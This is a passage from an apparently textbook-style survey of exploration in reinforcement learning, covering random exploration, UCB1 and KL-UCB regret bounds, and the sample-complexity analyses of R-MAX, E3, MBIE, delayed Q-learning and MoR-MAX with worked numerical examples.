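The optimistic agent from the corridor example would need at most 819 steps to reach state 40, and this bound grows roughly as n². The random agent has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting there in that many steps. Yet it satisfies the visiting condition for Q-learning to converge, because it would try every state-action pair infinitely often if it ran forever.

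Q-learning can behave like this random agent. Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent whose estimates all start at zero and that receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. Until it first reaches the goal, every update leaves the estimates at zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action and wanders at random.

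Whitehead calculated how long this takes when every action can be undone. The time depends on the probability that a random action takes the agent further from the goal, counting only actions that change its distance. If this probability is above one half, the search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal. If it is exactly one half and the agent starts at a fixed distance, the growth is linear. With a 55% chance of moving away and a 45% chance of moving closer, each extra unit of distance eventually multiplies the time by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, so ten extra units multiply it by about seven. Whitehead thought moving away would be more likely than moving closer in many interesting tasks. For example, a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than to make progress.

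Random exploration is therefore not always slow. If a wrong action on the 40-state chain moved the agent back one state, or left it in place if it was in the first state, a random agent would reach state 40 in 1,560 steps on average instead of 1.1 trillion.

Koenig and Simmons (1996) found a broad class of environments that are easy in this way. These are deterministic environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, and each state has as many actions leading into it as out of it. In these environments, even some methods that can take exponential time elsewhere find the goal in polynomial time. Grid mazes and sliding-tile puzzles usually belong to this class, so they are poor tests of whether one exploration method is generally better than another.

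One of the methods they analysed is edge counting, in which the agent always takes the action it has tried least often in its current state. Claude Shannon used it in the late 1940s for an electronic mouse that searched a maze. Although the agent tries all the actions in a state about equally often, it can take 3 × 2^(n − 2) − 2 steps to reach the goal on a chain of n states where wrong actions lead back to the start. For 40 states, that is about 825 billion steps. The agent keeps repeating actions that it has already seen fail, because it only counts its trials and ignores where they led. It therefore visits the early states over and over and hardly ever reaches the later ones.

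A small change to the rewards makes Q-learning much faster. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) also started every estimate at zero but gave the agent a reward of −1 for each action. The true values are now negative, so zero is an optimistic initial value. In deterministic environments where every state can be reached from every other, this agent always finds a goal in a number of steps that grows at most as n³. Koenig and Simmons proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that raising the starting estimates instead of changing the rewards can also avoid exponential growth in the number of steps.

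The bound is n³, compared with n² for the chain, because a state may have many actions instead of two. In the worst case, the agent has about n² actions to try, and after most of them it has to walk back through a number of states proportional to n. Koenig and Simmons showed that no method that starts without knowing where its actions lead can improve on this growth rate in every environment. But in some environments, an agent that learns a map and uses it to take shortcuts needs only about n² steps where ordinary Q-learning can need n³.

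### The order in which the agent covers the pairs

Even an agent that visits every relevant state-action pair may take more steps than necessary. *Explicit Planning for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Tang and Yao, 2019) argues that methods such as R-MAX waste steps because they choose where to explore next greedily. In its approach, the agent is given the number of additional trials each pair needs and looks for the plan that completes them all in the fewest steps on average.

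A tower with two columns of states illustrates the problem. The agent climbs the left column one level at a time and can cross to the right column at any level. After crossing, it has to go down to the bottom, and then it returns to the start. Each state in the right column offers several actions with unknown rewards, and the agent needs to try each action a certain number of times.

Suppose the tower has 20 levels, with two actions in each right-hand state and ten trials needed for each action. The best plan is to climb to the top every time and try one action in each state on the way down. Each circuit takes 40 steps, and the agent needs 20 circuits, for a total of 800 steps.

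An agent that always heads for the nearest state-action pair that needs more trials crosses over at the bottom first. It repeats that short loop until the lowest state needs no more trials, then moves up one level and does the same. Each time it comes down from a higher level, it passes through states that need no more trials. It takes 8,400 steps to collect the same data, and its disadvantage grows with the height of the tower.

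Zhang and colleagues call this a distance trap. They also describe reward traps, in which the agent takes the action with the higher expected reward even though another action would let it finish exploring sooner.

An epsilon-greedy agent does far worse if it finds a small reward at the bottom of the tower before it sees a large one at the top. With ε = 0.1, it has a 1 in 20 chance at each level of climbing instead of crossing over to collect the reward it knows about. Even in a tower of ten levels, it would reach the top on about one trip in 512 billion.

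However, Zhang and colleagues show that finding the best plan is NP-hard, even if every action has a predictable result and no pair needs more than one trial, so no efficient method is known for solving the problem exactly. Their algorithm has to consider every combination of trials still to be done, which means more than 10^41 combinations in the 20-level tower.

The agent would also need to know where its actions lead, which it is still learning. Zhang and colleagues suggest planning with the agent's current model of the environment and revising the plan as the model improves. They leave a faster, approximate method to future work.

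## How does optimism guarantee performance when one choice is repeated?

In a bandit problem, the agent only has to decide how many times to try each action, so the benefit of optimism is much easier to prove than in a problem with many states. The best-known proof is for an algorithm called UCB1.

### The UCB1 rule

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1 for rewards between 0 and 1. The agent first tries every action once. On each later step t, it takes the action with the highest value of

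average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that action and ln is the natural logarithm. The agent needs no other information about the rewards, and it doesn't need to know how long it will run.

The bonus shrinks when the agent tries the action and grows slowly when it doesn't. At step 1,000, an action with 100 trials has a bonus of 0.37. If the agent ignored that action until step 100,000, its bonus would rise to 0.48. Kaelbling's interval estimation uses a fixed confidence level, so the upper end of an action's interval doesn't rise while the agent ignores it. Under a 95% interval, an action that has succeeded in 50 of 100 trials has an upper end about 0.10 above its average, however much time has passed.

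UCB1 simplifies older methods. The upper bounds that Lai and Robbins used in 1985 were generally hard to compute because they depended on the whole sequence of rewards from an action. Agrawal showed in 1995 that the bounds could be computed from the total reward alone. Auer and colleagues adapted Agrawal's rule into UCB1 and proved a guarantee that holds after any number of steps, whereas earlier guarantees held only as the number of steps approached infinity.

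### Where the bonus comes from

The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how misleading an average can be. If an agent collects n independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is too low by c or more is at most

e^(−2nc²).

The same limit applies to an average that is too high. With 100 trials, for example, the probability that the average is at least 0.1 below the true mean is at most e^(−2), or about 14%.

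UCB1 sets c equal to the bonus, √(2 ln t / n). The n cancels, and the limit on the probability of an error this large becomes e^(−4 ln t), which is 1/t⁴. At step 10, this limit is 1 in 10,000 for any given number of trials, and it falls as t grows.

### Why the agent stops choosing a worse action

Suppose the agent takes a worse action on step t, and let d be that action's gap. At least one of these statements must then be true:

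- The best action has been unlucky, so that its average plus its bonus is no higher than its true mean.
- The worse action has been lucky, so that its average exceeds its true mean by at least its bonus.
- The worse action has had too few trials, so that twice its bonus is more than d.

To see why, suppose all three are false. Write μ for the worse action's true mean, so that the best action's true mean is μ + d. Then

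best action's upper bound > μ + d ≥ μ + 2 × (worse action's bonus) > worse action's upper bound.

The agent would therefore have preferred the best action.

The shortage of trials can't last, because twice the bonus is more than d only while n is below 8 ln t / d². Once the agent has tried the worse action 8 ln T / d² times, it can take that action again before step T only through bad luck with one of the two averages.

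Bad luck adds fewer than four trials on average, even if the agent runs forever. For any given pair of trial counts, the probability that either average is off by its bonus is at most 2/t⁴. The counts depend on the rewards, so Auer and colleagues allow for every pair the two actions could have reached by step t. There are at most t² such pairs, which makes the total probability at most 2/t². Adding this up over all steps gives 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/3, or about 3.3 trials.

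With one more trial for rounding, the expected number of trials of the worse action after T steps is at most

8 ln T / d² + 1 + π²/3.

Each of those trials adds d to the regret, so the action contributes at most 8 ln T / d + (1 + π²/3)d in total. If there are several worse actions, the regret is the sum of their contributions.

### The bound in numbers

For the actions that pay with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, d is 0.1 and the bound on regret is 80 ln T + 0.4. The table compares this bound with the expected regret of the greedy agent from the first section, which is at least 0.02T.

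| Steps | UCB1, at most | Greedy agent, at least | Worse action on every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 737 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 921 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,106 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Running for ten times as many steps adds only about 184 to UCB1's bound but multiplies the greedy agent's loss by ten. The bound is not very informative for short runs. Below about 7,100 steps, it is higher than the loss from taking the worse action every time, and it is lower than the greedy agent's loss only after about 43,000 steps.

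Optimism makes the agent try every action, but the agent needs fewer trials to rule out a worse one. Suppose we add a third action that never pays, with a gap of 0.6. Over 100,000 steps, UCB1 tries it at most about 260 times on average, compared with at most about 9,200 for the 0.5 action. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 would pick each of the three actions at random about 3,300 times.

An agent that explores at random can also achieve logarithmic regret if it reduces its exploration at the right rate. Auer and colleagues prove this for an epsilon-greedy agent whose ε falls in proportion to 1/t. However, their agent has to know a lower limit on the gap between the best action and the second best, which UCB1 doesn't need.

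### How few trials could be enough?

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no reasonable method can avoid logarithmic regret, and they worked out how much of it is unavoidable.

The easiest case is an action that never succeeds. An action with a success rate of 0.6 has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing 13 times in a row, so an agent with 100,000 steps to take can reasonably drop an action after 13 straight failures. If the agent is wrong, it loses at most 0.4 per step for 100,000 steps, but this happens so rarely that the expected loss is less than one unit. Cappé, Garivier and colleagues (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation*, use the same reasoning to explain why 1/T is the right level of risk, where T is the number of steps.

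An action that pays half the time takes much longer to rule out, because its results look more like those of a 0.6 action. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how fast the evidence builds up. For rewards of 1 or 0, it is

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If an action's true success rate is q, the probability that its observed rate over n trials is near a lower value p is roughly e^(−n kl(p, q)). For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the divergence is 0.0204. The probability falls to 1/T after ln T / 0.0204 trials, or about 564 when T is 100,000. Each trial adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of about 56. In general, the Lai–Robbins lower bound for this pair is about 4.9 ln T.

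The bound applies only to methods whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem of the same kind. Without that condition, an agent that always took the 0.6 action would be a counterexample, since it has no regret here. The condition excludes this agent because it would do very badly if the payoffs were swapped.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a proof that any agent that explores too little breaks this condition. Suppose an agent tries the 0.5 action only half as often as the bound requires. In a second problem, that action pays slightly more than 0.6 and is therefore the best. With a probability of about 1/√T, its trials there look just like those of a 0.5 action, so the agent gives it up as it did in the first problem. The agent's expected regret in the second problem then grows roughly as T × 1/√T = √T, which breaks the condition.

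Like the condition, the bound describes what happens as T grows without limit, so 56 is not a strict minimum for a run of 100,000 steps. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) reports simulations with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 in which good methods tried the worse action clearly less often than the formula suggests, even after 20,000 steps.

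### Closing the gap with KL-UCB

UCB1's guarantee of 921 is about 16 times the Lai–Robbins figure of 56. Part of this difference comes from the proof, which allows for a worse action whose average is too high by a whole bonus, although this rarely happens. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report a sharper analysis by Garivier and Cappé that cuts the main term for UCB1's bonus to a quarter, or about 230. Most of the remaining difference comes from the bonus, which is wider than necessary. Garivier and Cappé show that replacing it with √((ln t + 3 ln ln t) / (2n)) reduces the main term to 5 ln T, or about 58.

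Their KL-UCB algorithm also replaces Hoeffding's inequality with the divergence. An action's upper bound is now the highest success rate q for which

n × kl(average, q) ≤ ln t + 3 ln ln t.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the regret of KL-UCB approaches the Lai–Robbins bound as T grows. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) credits the first method of this type to Lai, who proved in 1987 that it reached the bound in the limit. Garivier and Cappé also bound the number of trials after any finite number of steps.

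| Result for the 0.5 and 0.6 actions | Main term | At 100,000 steps | At 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1, original proof | 80 ln T | 921 | 1,105 |
| UCB1, sharper proof | 20 ln T | 230 | 276 |
| Narrower Hoeffding bonus | 5 ln T | 58 | 69 |
| KL-UCB | 4.9 ln T | 56 | 68 |
| Lai–Robbins lower bound | 4.9 ln T | 56 | 68 |

These figures leave out terms that grow more slowly than ln T, but those terms can still matter. At step 100,000, for example, 3 ln ln t is nearly two-thirds as large as ln t. The proof uses the 3 ln ln t term, but Garivier and Cappé recommend dropping it in practice.

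The divergence makes little difference for this pair because Hoeffding's inequality is nearly exact for success rates around one half, but the inequality is much too loose near 0 and 1, where results vary less. If an action has failed on all of its 100 trials by step 100,000, its upper bound is 0.48 under UCB1, 0.24 with the narrower bonus and 0.11 under KL-UCB, ignoring the ln ln t terms.

Low success rates are common in online advertising, where few people click. Garivier and Cappé simulated such a problem with ten actions. The best action gave a reward with probability 0.1, and the others with probability 0.05, 0.02 or 0.01. By their formulas, the main term of the regret bound is about 65 ln T with the narrower Hoeffding bonus and 17 ln T with KL-UCB. In 50,000 simulated runs, KL-UCB's regret was close to the lower bound and clearly below that of the Hoeffding version.

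KL-UCB's guarantee holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, but the guarantee isn't always the best possible. Garivier and Cappé tested KL-UCB on rewards that varied much less than all-or-nothing payoffs with the same averages. It was clearly suboptimal, and a version designed for that type of reward did much better.

### The hardest problem for a given number of steps

All these bounds have the gap in the denominator, so they become very large when two actions are almost equally good. The actual regret doesn't, because an agent that confuses two nearly equal actions loses little each time. With two actions, no agent's regret can exceed dT, the gap times the number of steps. At 100,000 steps, this limit and UCB1's bound are both about 3,000 when the gap is about 0.03, so UCB1's regret stays below roughly 3,000 for every gap.

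With K actions, the worst-case regret of UCB1 over T steps grows at most as √(KT ln T), and no method can improve on √(KT) by more than a constant factor. The √(KT) limit comes from estimation error. If the agent divides T steps equally among K actions, its estimate of each action's average reward is typically wrong by about √(K/T). The agent can't reliably detect a gap of that size, so it may lose about √(K/T) per step on a large share of the T steps, for a total of about √(KT). At this rate, quadrupling the number of steps doubles the worst-case regret.

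This is consistent with the logarithmic bounds. Those bounds apply to a fixed gap as T grows, so the agent eventually has enough data to detect the gap. In the worst case, T is fixed first, and the gap is then chosen to be the hardest to detect in T steps.

For many years, researchers used separate methods to achieve the Lai–Robbins bound and the √(KT) rate. Ménard and Garivier (2017), in *A minimax and asymptotically optimal algorithm for stochastic bandits*, proved that a variant called kl-UCB++ achieves both. It removes the bonus completely once an action has had about T/K trials, so the agent must know T in advance. In the hardest problems, trying a worse action more often than that would lose too much reward.

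The worst-case improvement is mostly theoretical. For rewards between 0 and 1, Ménard and Garivier prove a bound of about 38√(KT) for kl-UCB++. UCB1's bound is about √(8KT ln T), which is lower unless T has nearly 80 digits. The constant 38 comes from the proof, so kl-UCB++ may well do better than its bound in practice.

### The unlucky best action

Kaelbling and colleagues worried in 1996 that an optimistic agent might still abandon the best action after an unlucky start. A high starting value can only make this less likely, but the growing ln t term in UCB1 deals with the problem.

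In the earlier example of a steady action worth 0.5 and a variable one worth 0.8, an agent that started with five imaginary successes per action abandoned the better action in about one run in a thousand. In each such run the agent loses 0.3 per step, so the expected loss is about 29 over 100,000 steps and 290 over a million. The expected loss keeps growing in proportion to T, as it does for the greedy agent.

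More optimism can help, but the right amount depends on both the gap between the actions' average rewards and the length of the run, and the agent may know neither. With nine imaginary successes, the expected loss over 100,000 steps falls to about 0.1. But if the variable action succeeded with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, the agent would abandon it with probability (2/3)^9, or 2.6%, and the expected loss would be about 260.

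In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove that this weakness is general. They study customers who arrive one at a time, read all the earlier reviews of two products and buy the one that looks better. Together, the customers behave like a single bandit agent. Each customer's estimate of a product may be optimistic or pessimistic, but it must stay within √(η/n) of the product's average rating, where η is a fixed number.

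If both products' true averages are away from 0 and 1, then with probability at least e^(−Cη), for some constant C, all but a few customers buy the worse one. In the proof, this happens when the better product's first reviews put its average well below the other's, and the worse product's average never falls far enough to close the gap. These two events are independent, and each has some chance of occurring. When both occur, a bonus of fixed size is too small to make anyone try the better product again.

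Raising η makes this failure exponentially rarer but never eliminates it, so the regret still grows in proportion to T. Banihashem and colleagues show that their result also covers greedy agents that start from a fixed number of imaginary successes and failures. The result applies to interval estimation with a 95% interval too, with η = 0.96, because the upper end of the interval is never more than √(0.96/n) above the average.

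If η grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, T, the chance of this failure falls as a power of T. With a large enough multiple of ln T, it falls at least as fast as 1/T. The failure adds at most T times that chance to regret, so its contribution stays bounded. UCB1 uses 2 ln t in place of η, so the agent never gives up an action for good, but it returns to a worse action increasingly rarely. By the sharper analysis, the limit on trials of the 0.5 action rises by only about 460 each time the number of steps grows tenfold.

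Banihashem and colleagues prove that regret is still logarithmic when only a small, constant fraction of customers use a bonus that grows in this way, even if the others are moderately pessimistic. The optimists try the better product often enough to correct its rating, and the others then buy it too.

These guarantees all concern average regret, so an individual run can still go badly. Garivier and Cappé explain that regret is of order ln T in most runs, but in a few, an unlucky start keeps the agent on a worse action for a very long time. They ran 50,000 simulations per experiment because riskier methods looked better than they were in results from 1,000 or fewer. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that for UCB, the probability of regret proportional to T falls only as a power of T. They cite Salomon and Audibert's proof that, in general, methods can't make such runs exponentially rare without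 knowing T in advance.

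## How many mistakes can an optimistic agent make when actions have delayed effects?

The proof for UCB1 bounds how many times the agent tries each worse action, and it handles each action separately. In an MDP, the state-action pairs depend on each other, because a wrong estimate for one pair affects the agent's plans in every state that leads there.

E3, from 1998, was the first algorithm proved to learn efficiently in general MDPs. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gives the full analysis. In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) proved a similar result for R-MAX, a simpler algorithm that relies on optimism alone. They presented their proof as a formal justification for optimism, a heuristic that Kaelbling and colleagues had listed as ad hoc.

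### R-MAX step by step

Brafman and Tennenholtz measured average reward per step. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analyses a version for discounted rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no state-action pair can be worth more than Vmax = 1/(1 − γ). The agent also has a threshold m, the number of times it must try a pair before using its data on that pair. It then works as follows.

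1. Mark every pair as unknown and value it at Vmax, as if it led to the maximum reward for ever.
2. In the current state, take the action with the highest value.
3. If that pair is unknown, record the reward and the next state.
4. If this was the pair's m-th trial, mark the pair as known. Replace the imaginary outcome with the average reward and the observed frequencies of the next states, and recalculate the values of all known pairs.
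5. Go back to step 2.

The agent replaces a pair's optimistic value with an estimate from data in a single step. With m = 10, a pair that has given no reward in nine trials still has a value of Vmax. After the tenth trial, the agent uses all ten results to model the pair. If seven of them led to state 5 and three to state 8, the model gives those states probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The agent ignores any later data on the pair, so it has to replan at most S × A times.

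The agent must know the maximum reward in advance. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest it could start with a guess and raise the guess whenever it receives a reward as large as the guess, but they say this needs a more rigorous justification.

### E3 chooses openly between exploring and exploiting

E3 stands for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". It classifies whole states as known or unknown, and a state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. In a known state, it computes two separate plans from its model of the known states:

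- The exploitation plan collects as much reward as possible without counting anything outside the known states.
- The exploration plan ignores rewards and maximises the chance of leaving the known states within a fixed number of steps.

Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of these plans is useful. If the best policy earns nearly all its reward inside the known states, the exploitation plan can do about as well. Otherwise, the best policy must have a reasonable chance of leaving those states, and the exploration plan is at least as likely to do so.

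To choose between the plans, the agent has to compare its exploitation plan's return with the best possible return, which it normally doesn't know. Kearns and Singh instead have the agent explore whenever the exploration plan has a large enough chance of success. As a result, the agent explores every state it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits anything. They suggest that a practical version should balance exploration and exploitation better.

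R-MAX makes a single plan, comparing unknown state-action pairs directly with known rewards. The agent can skip an unknown pair if it already gets enough reward elsewhere, and it never has to decide whether it is exploring or exploiting.

This also helps in games, for which Brafman and Tennenholtz designed R-MAX. An opponent may be able to stop an exploring agent from reaching anything new, but only by keeping it in known states, where the model is accurate, so the agent earns roughly the reward it planned for.

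### Why the mistakes run out

A mistake here is a step on which the agent's expected future reward is more than ε below V(s), the optimum from its current state s. The proof that R-MAX makes a limited number of mistakes uses an imaginary "half-real" environment that lies between the agent's model and reality. In this environment, known pairs behave as they do in reality, while unknown pairs lead to the maximum reward forever.

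Replacing the outcome of an unknown pair with the maximum reward can't lower the value of any policy, so the best policy in the half-real environment has a value of at least V(s). The agent's model estimates this environment. If the estimates are accurate enough, the value of the agent's plan in the model is at least V(s) − η, where η is a small allowance for error.

**Accuracy.** If the agent has tried each known pair enough times, the value it expects is also at most η above what its plan would earn in the half-real environment.

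The half-real environment differs from reality only at unknown pairs. With probability p, the agent tries an unknown pair within the next H steps, in which case the half-real environment can overstate the agent's reward by at most Vmax. Otherwise, the agent gets the same rewards in both environments over those steps. Setting H = Vmax ln(Vmax/η) makes all rewards after step H worth at most another η.

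Together, these give

actual value ≥ V(s) − 3η − p × Vmax.

Let η = ε/4. If p is below ε/(4Vmax), the agent's actual value is within ε of the optimum, so the step isn't a mistake. The agent can therefore make a mistake only when its chance of reaching an unknown pair soon is at least ε/(4Vmax).

Such chances can't continue indefinitely, because a pair stops being unknown after m trials. The agent can make at most S × A × m visits to unknown pairs in its whole life. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, Vmax is 10, H is about 37 steps, and the threshold for p is 2.5%. On average, a visit then needs at most 40 stretches of 37 steps, so the agent makes at most about 1,480 mistakes per visit. In general, the number of mistakes is at most about

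S × A × m × H × 4Vmax/ε.

To hold with probability 1 − δ instead of on average, the bound needs an extra factor that grows with ln(1/δ).

The agent doesn't need to try all of the best policy's state-action pairs (a traverse event). It can leave a pair unknown if the pair is so hard to reach that it has little effect on the value.

### How many trials make a pair known

The accuracy step determines m. For each pair, the agent has to estimate the probabilities of up to S next states. Strehl and colleagues measure the error by adding up the differences between the estimated and true probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ′, this total error after m trials is no more than

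√(2[ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ′)] / m).

To keep the total error below 0.1 with 95% confidence, the agent needs to try the pair about 2,000 times if there are 10 states, and about 14,500 times if there are 100. The number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, S.

Small errors also add up over a long plan, so the agent needs more precision when the future matters more. Strehl and colleagues find that m has to be about S × Vmax⁴/ε², leaving out constants and logarithms. Putting this into the count of mistakes, with H roughly equal to Vmax, gives

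S × A × (S × Vmax⁴/ε²) × Vmax × Vmax/ε = S²A × Vmax⁶/ε³.

This sample-complexity bound for R-MAX is polynomial, whereas random exploration on the chains described earlier took a number of steps that grew exponentially with the number of states. But the bound's exponents are high, so halving ε multiplies it by 8, as does doubling both the number of states and the number of actions.

Prior knowledge can lower the bound on mistakes. The agent may start its value estimate for a state-action pair below Vmax, as long as the estimate is no lower than the pair's true value. With high probability, it then never tries a pair whose starting estimate is more than ε below V(s), so the bound doesn't have to count such pairs. For example, if prior knowledge rules out three of the four actions in every state, the bound falls by three quarters.

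### Model-based interval estimation

R-MAX does not use its data on a state-action pair until it has tried the pair m times. Strehl and Littman analyse a more gradual method, model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which extends Kaelbling's interval estimation to MDPs. An MBIE agent uses its data from the first trial onward and becomes less optimistic about a pair as the data accumulate.

For each state-action pair, the agent keeps a confidence interval for the average reward and a set of plausible probabilities for the next state. It then plans with the most favourable values of both, which for the probabilities means moving as much weight as the data allow from the worst next states to the best one.

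Suppose a pair has led to a state worth 10 in 50% of its trials, to one worth 6 in 30%, and to one worth 0 in 20%. The average value of the next state is 6.8. If the total error in these probabilities could plausibly be 0.3, the agent moves 0.15 of probability from the worst state to the best. The probabilities become 65%, 30% and 5%, and the average rises to 8.3. With more trials, the plausible error shrinks and the optimistic average moves back towards the true value.

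A simpler version, MBIE-EB, plans with the observed frequencies and adds a bonus of β/√n to the value of each pair, where n is the number of trials and

β = Vmax √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2).

As in R-MAX, m limits how many trials of each pair the agent uses. Strehl and Littman include this limit mainly for the proof. They found that the algorithm performed better in experiments when m was very large or infinite.

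The proof for MBIE has the same structure as the one for R-MAX and gives the same bound apart from logarithmic factors, but the bound doesn't reflect MBIE's main advantage. In a problem with one state, R-MAX tries every action m times, even one that fails every time, whereas MBIE stops trying an action as soon as the top of its interval falls below that of a better one. Strehl and Littman use this to argue that MBIE is provably better than R-MAX in at least some MDPs.

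### Optimism without a model

Ordinary Q-learning can also be made optimistic by setting high initial values. Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, prove that if these values are large enough, an agent that always chooses greedily converges to a policy within ε of the optimum. The older convergence theorem required the agent to keep trying every state-action pair forever but didn't specify how to ensure this. Here, the high initial values lead the greedy agent to explore.

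They also introduce incremental Q-learning, which gradually raises the values of actions the agent isn't taking. Like the growing bonus in UCB1, this makes a neglected action look better over time. Incremental Q-learning converges to the optimal policy itself. However, these convergence results don't bound the number of mistakes the agent makes along the way.

Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a limit for an algorithm they call delayed Q-learning. It starts every estimate at Vmax and can change a state-action pair's estimate only after trying that pair m times. It computes the usual Q-learning target for each trial, then compares the average of the m targets with the current estimate.

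If the average is at least 2ε₁ below the current estimate, where ε₁ is a small fixed amount, the new estimate is the average plus ε₁. Otherwise, the estimate stays the same. For example, if ε₁ is 0.5 and the current estimate is 10, an average of 8 changes the estimate to 8.5, while an average of 9.2 leaves it at 10.

The added ε₁ offsets unlucky trials, so with high probability no estimate falls below the pair's true value. Estimates never rise, and each change lowers one by at least ε₁. With Vmax = 10 and ε₁ = 0.5, the agent can therefore change its estimate for a pair at most 20 times. If an attempt to lower an estimate fails and no other estimate has changed since the agent began collecting those trials, the agent stops collecting data on that pair until another estimate changes.

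The number of mistakes is at most about SA × Vmax⁸/ε⁴, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This grows in proportion to S, rather than S² as for R-MAX, because the agent estimates only one average for each state-action pair instead of a probability for every next state. But the agent may have to re-estimate that average many times, which makes the bound worse than R-MAX's for small ε and long horizons.

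### Closing the gap between the bounds

An algorithm without a model had the better bound in large environments. This seemed odd, because a model lets the agent apply each new piece of information everywhere at once, so it should need less exploration. Szita and Szepesvári (2010) argue in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* that the extra factor of S in R-MAX's bound came from how R-MAX uses its data.

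R-MAX bases all its later plans on the same m trials of a state-action pair, so those trials have to give an accurate average whatever values the next states turn out to have. Szita and Szepesvári's algorithm, MoR-MAX, keeps collecting fresh batches of m trials. Each batch only needs to give an accurate average for the values the agent had when it started the batch, so m only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of states, S.

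MoR-MAX updates its model of a state-action pair only if the pair's value has fallen noticeably since the last update, and it rejects any update that would raise the value. This limits the number of updates. However, it discards its old data whenever it starts a new batch, a step that Szita and Szepesvári themselves call strange and possibly unnecessary.

The bound for MoR-MAX is SA × Vmax⁶/ε², which improves on the bounds for both R-MAX and delayed Q-learning. It depends on a lemma about the number of mistakes that is stated without proof. The simpler counting argument used above for R-MAX would give MoR-MAX only the same rate as delayed Q-learning.

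To find out how much better any algorithm could do, Strehl and colleagues (2009) constructed an MDP that is hard to learn. It consists of many separate bandit problems, and after each choice the agent moves to one of them at random. In each problem, one action gives an average reward of 0.5 + ε. Every other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, except that one of them may do so with probability 0.5 + 2ε.

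Telling these probabilities apart takes about 1/ε² trials, and the agent has to do it for every action in every state. It learns nothing about one state from the others. The number of mistakes is therefore at least proportional to

(SA/ε²) × ln(S/δ).

| Result | Main term | For S = 100, A = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | S²A × Vmax⁶/ε³ | 320 billion |
| MBIE | S²A × Vmax⁶/ε³ | 320 billion |
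| Delayed Q-learning | SA × Vmax⁸/ε⁴ | 640 billion |
| MoR-MAX | SA × Vmax⁶/ε² | 1.6 billion |
| Lower bound from 2009 | SA/ε² | 1,600 |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it is useful only for comparing how the bounds scale. With these values of γ and ε, delayed Q-learning has a smaller main term than R-MAX once there are more than 200 states.

The full constants make the guarantees much weaker. By Szita and Szepesvári's formula, MoR-MAX needs m to be about 1.5 billion trials per pair in this example for a 95% guarantee. They note that people use much lower values in practice and describe all such bounds as extremely conservative, because the bounds cover the worst possible MDP.

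The lower bound has weaknesses too. It doesn't include Vmax, although Strehl and colleagues believed a more careful analysis would add a factor of Vmax². Their proof also covers only agents that choose actions deterministically and change their policy only in the state they have just visited, though they expected the result to hold without these conditions.

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proved a tighter lower bound on the number of mistakes that applies to all policies. They also analysed an algorithm that uses upper confidence bounds, for MDPs where each action has at most two possible next states. The upper bound on this algorithm's mistakes matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so optimism is close to the best possible approach for such MDPs by this measure.

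### What the count of mistakes leaves out

The bounds don't limit when the mistakes happen. Strehl and Littman explain that no algorithm could guarantee such a limit, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment and will have to learn once it gets there. If a door opens once in a million steps on average, the agent may behave almost perfectly for a million steps, then go through the door and start making mistakes. The agent also doesn't have to know whether it has finished learning.

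The count also doesn't show how much reward the agent loses through its mistakes. Strehl and Littman therefore propose another measure, average loss. For each step, they take the optimal value of the agent's current state and subtract the discounted reward the agent received from then on. They average these differences over the run. They prove that an algorithm with polynomial sample complexity also has a low average loss if the run is long enough.

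Both measures compare the agent with the best policy from the state it is in now, even if an earlier mistake put it there. Suppose the agent's first action leads irreversibly to one of two regions, and the best it can earn per step is 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. An agent that ends up in the worse region and acts perfectly there has made only one mistake, but on every later step it earns 0.8 less than it could have earned in the better region.

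Kearns and Singh explain that when rewards are discounted, the comparison has to start from the current state, because early rewards count most and an agent can't make up for what it loses while learning. With average reward, the agent can make up for those losses if it can still reach the good states. Brafman and Tennenholtz calculate that if learning takes L phases and the maximum reward is 1, about L/ε further phases of good behaviour bring the average within ε of its target. For 1,000 phases of learning and ε = 0.05, that is about 20,000 further phases.

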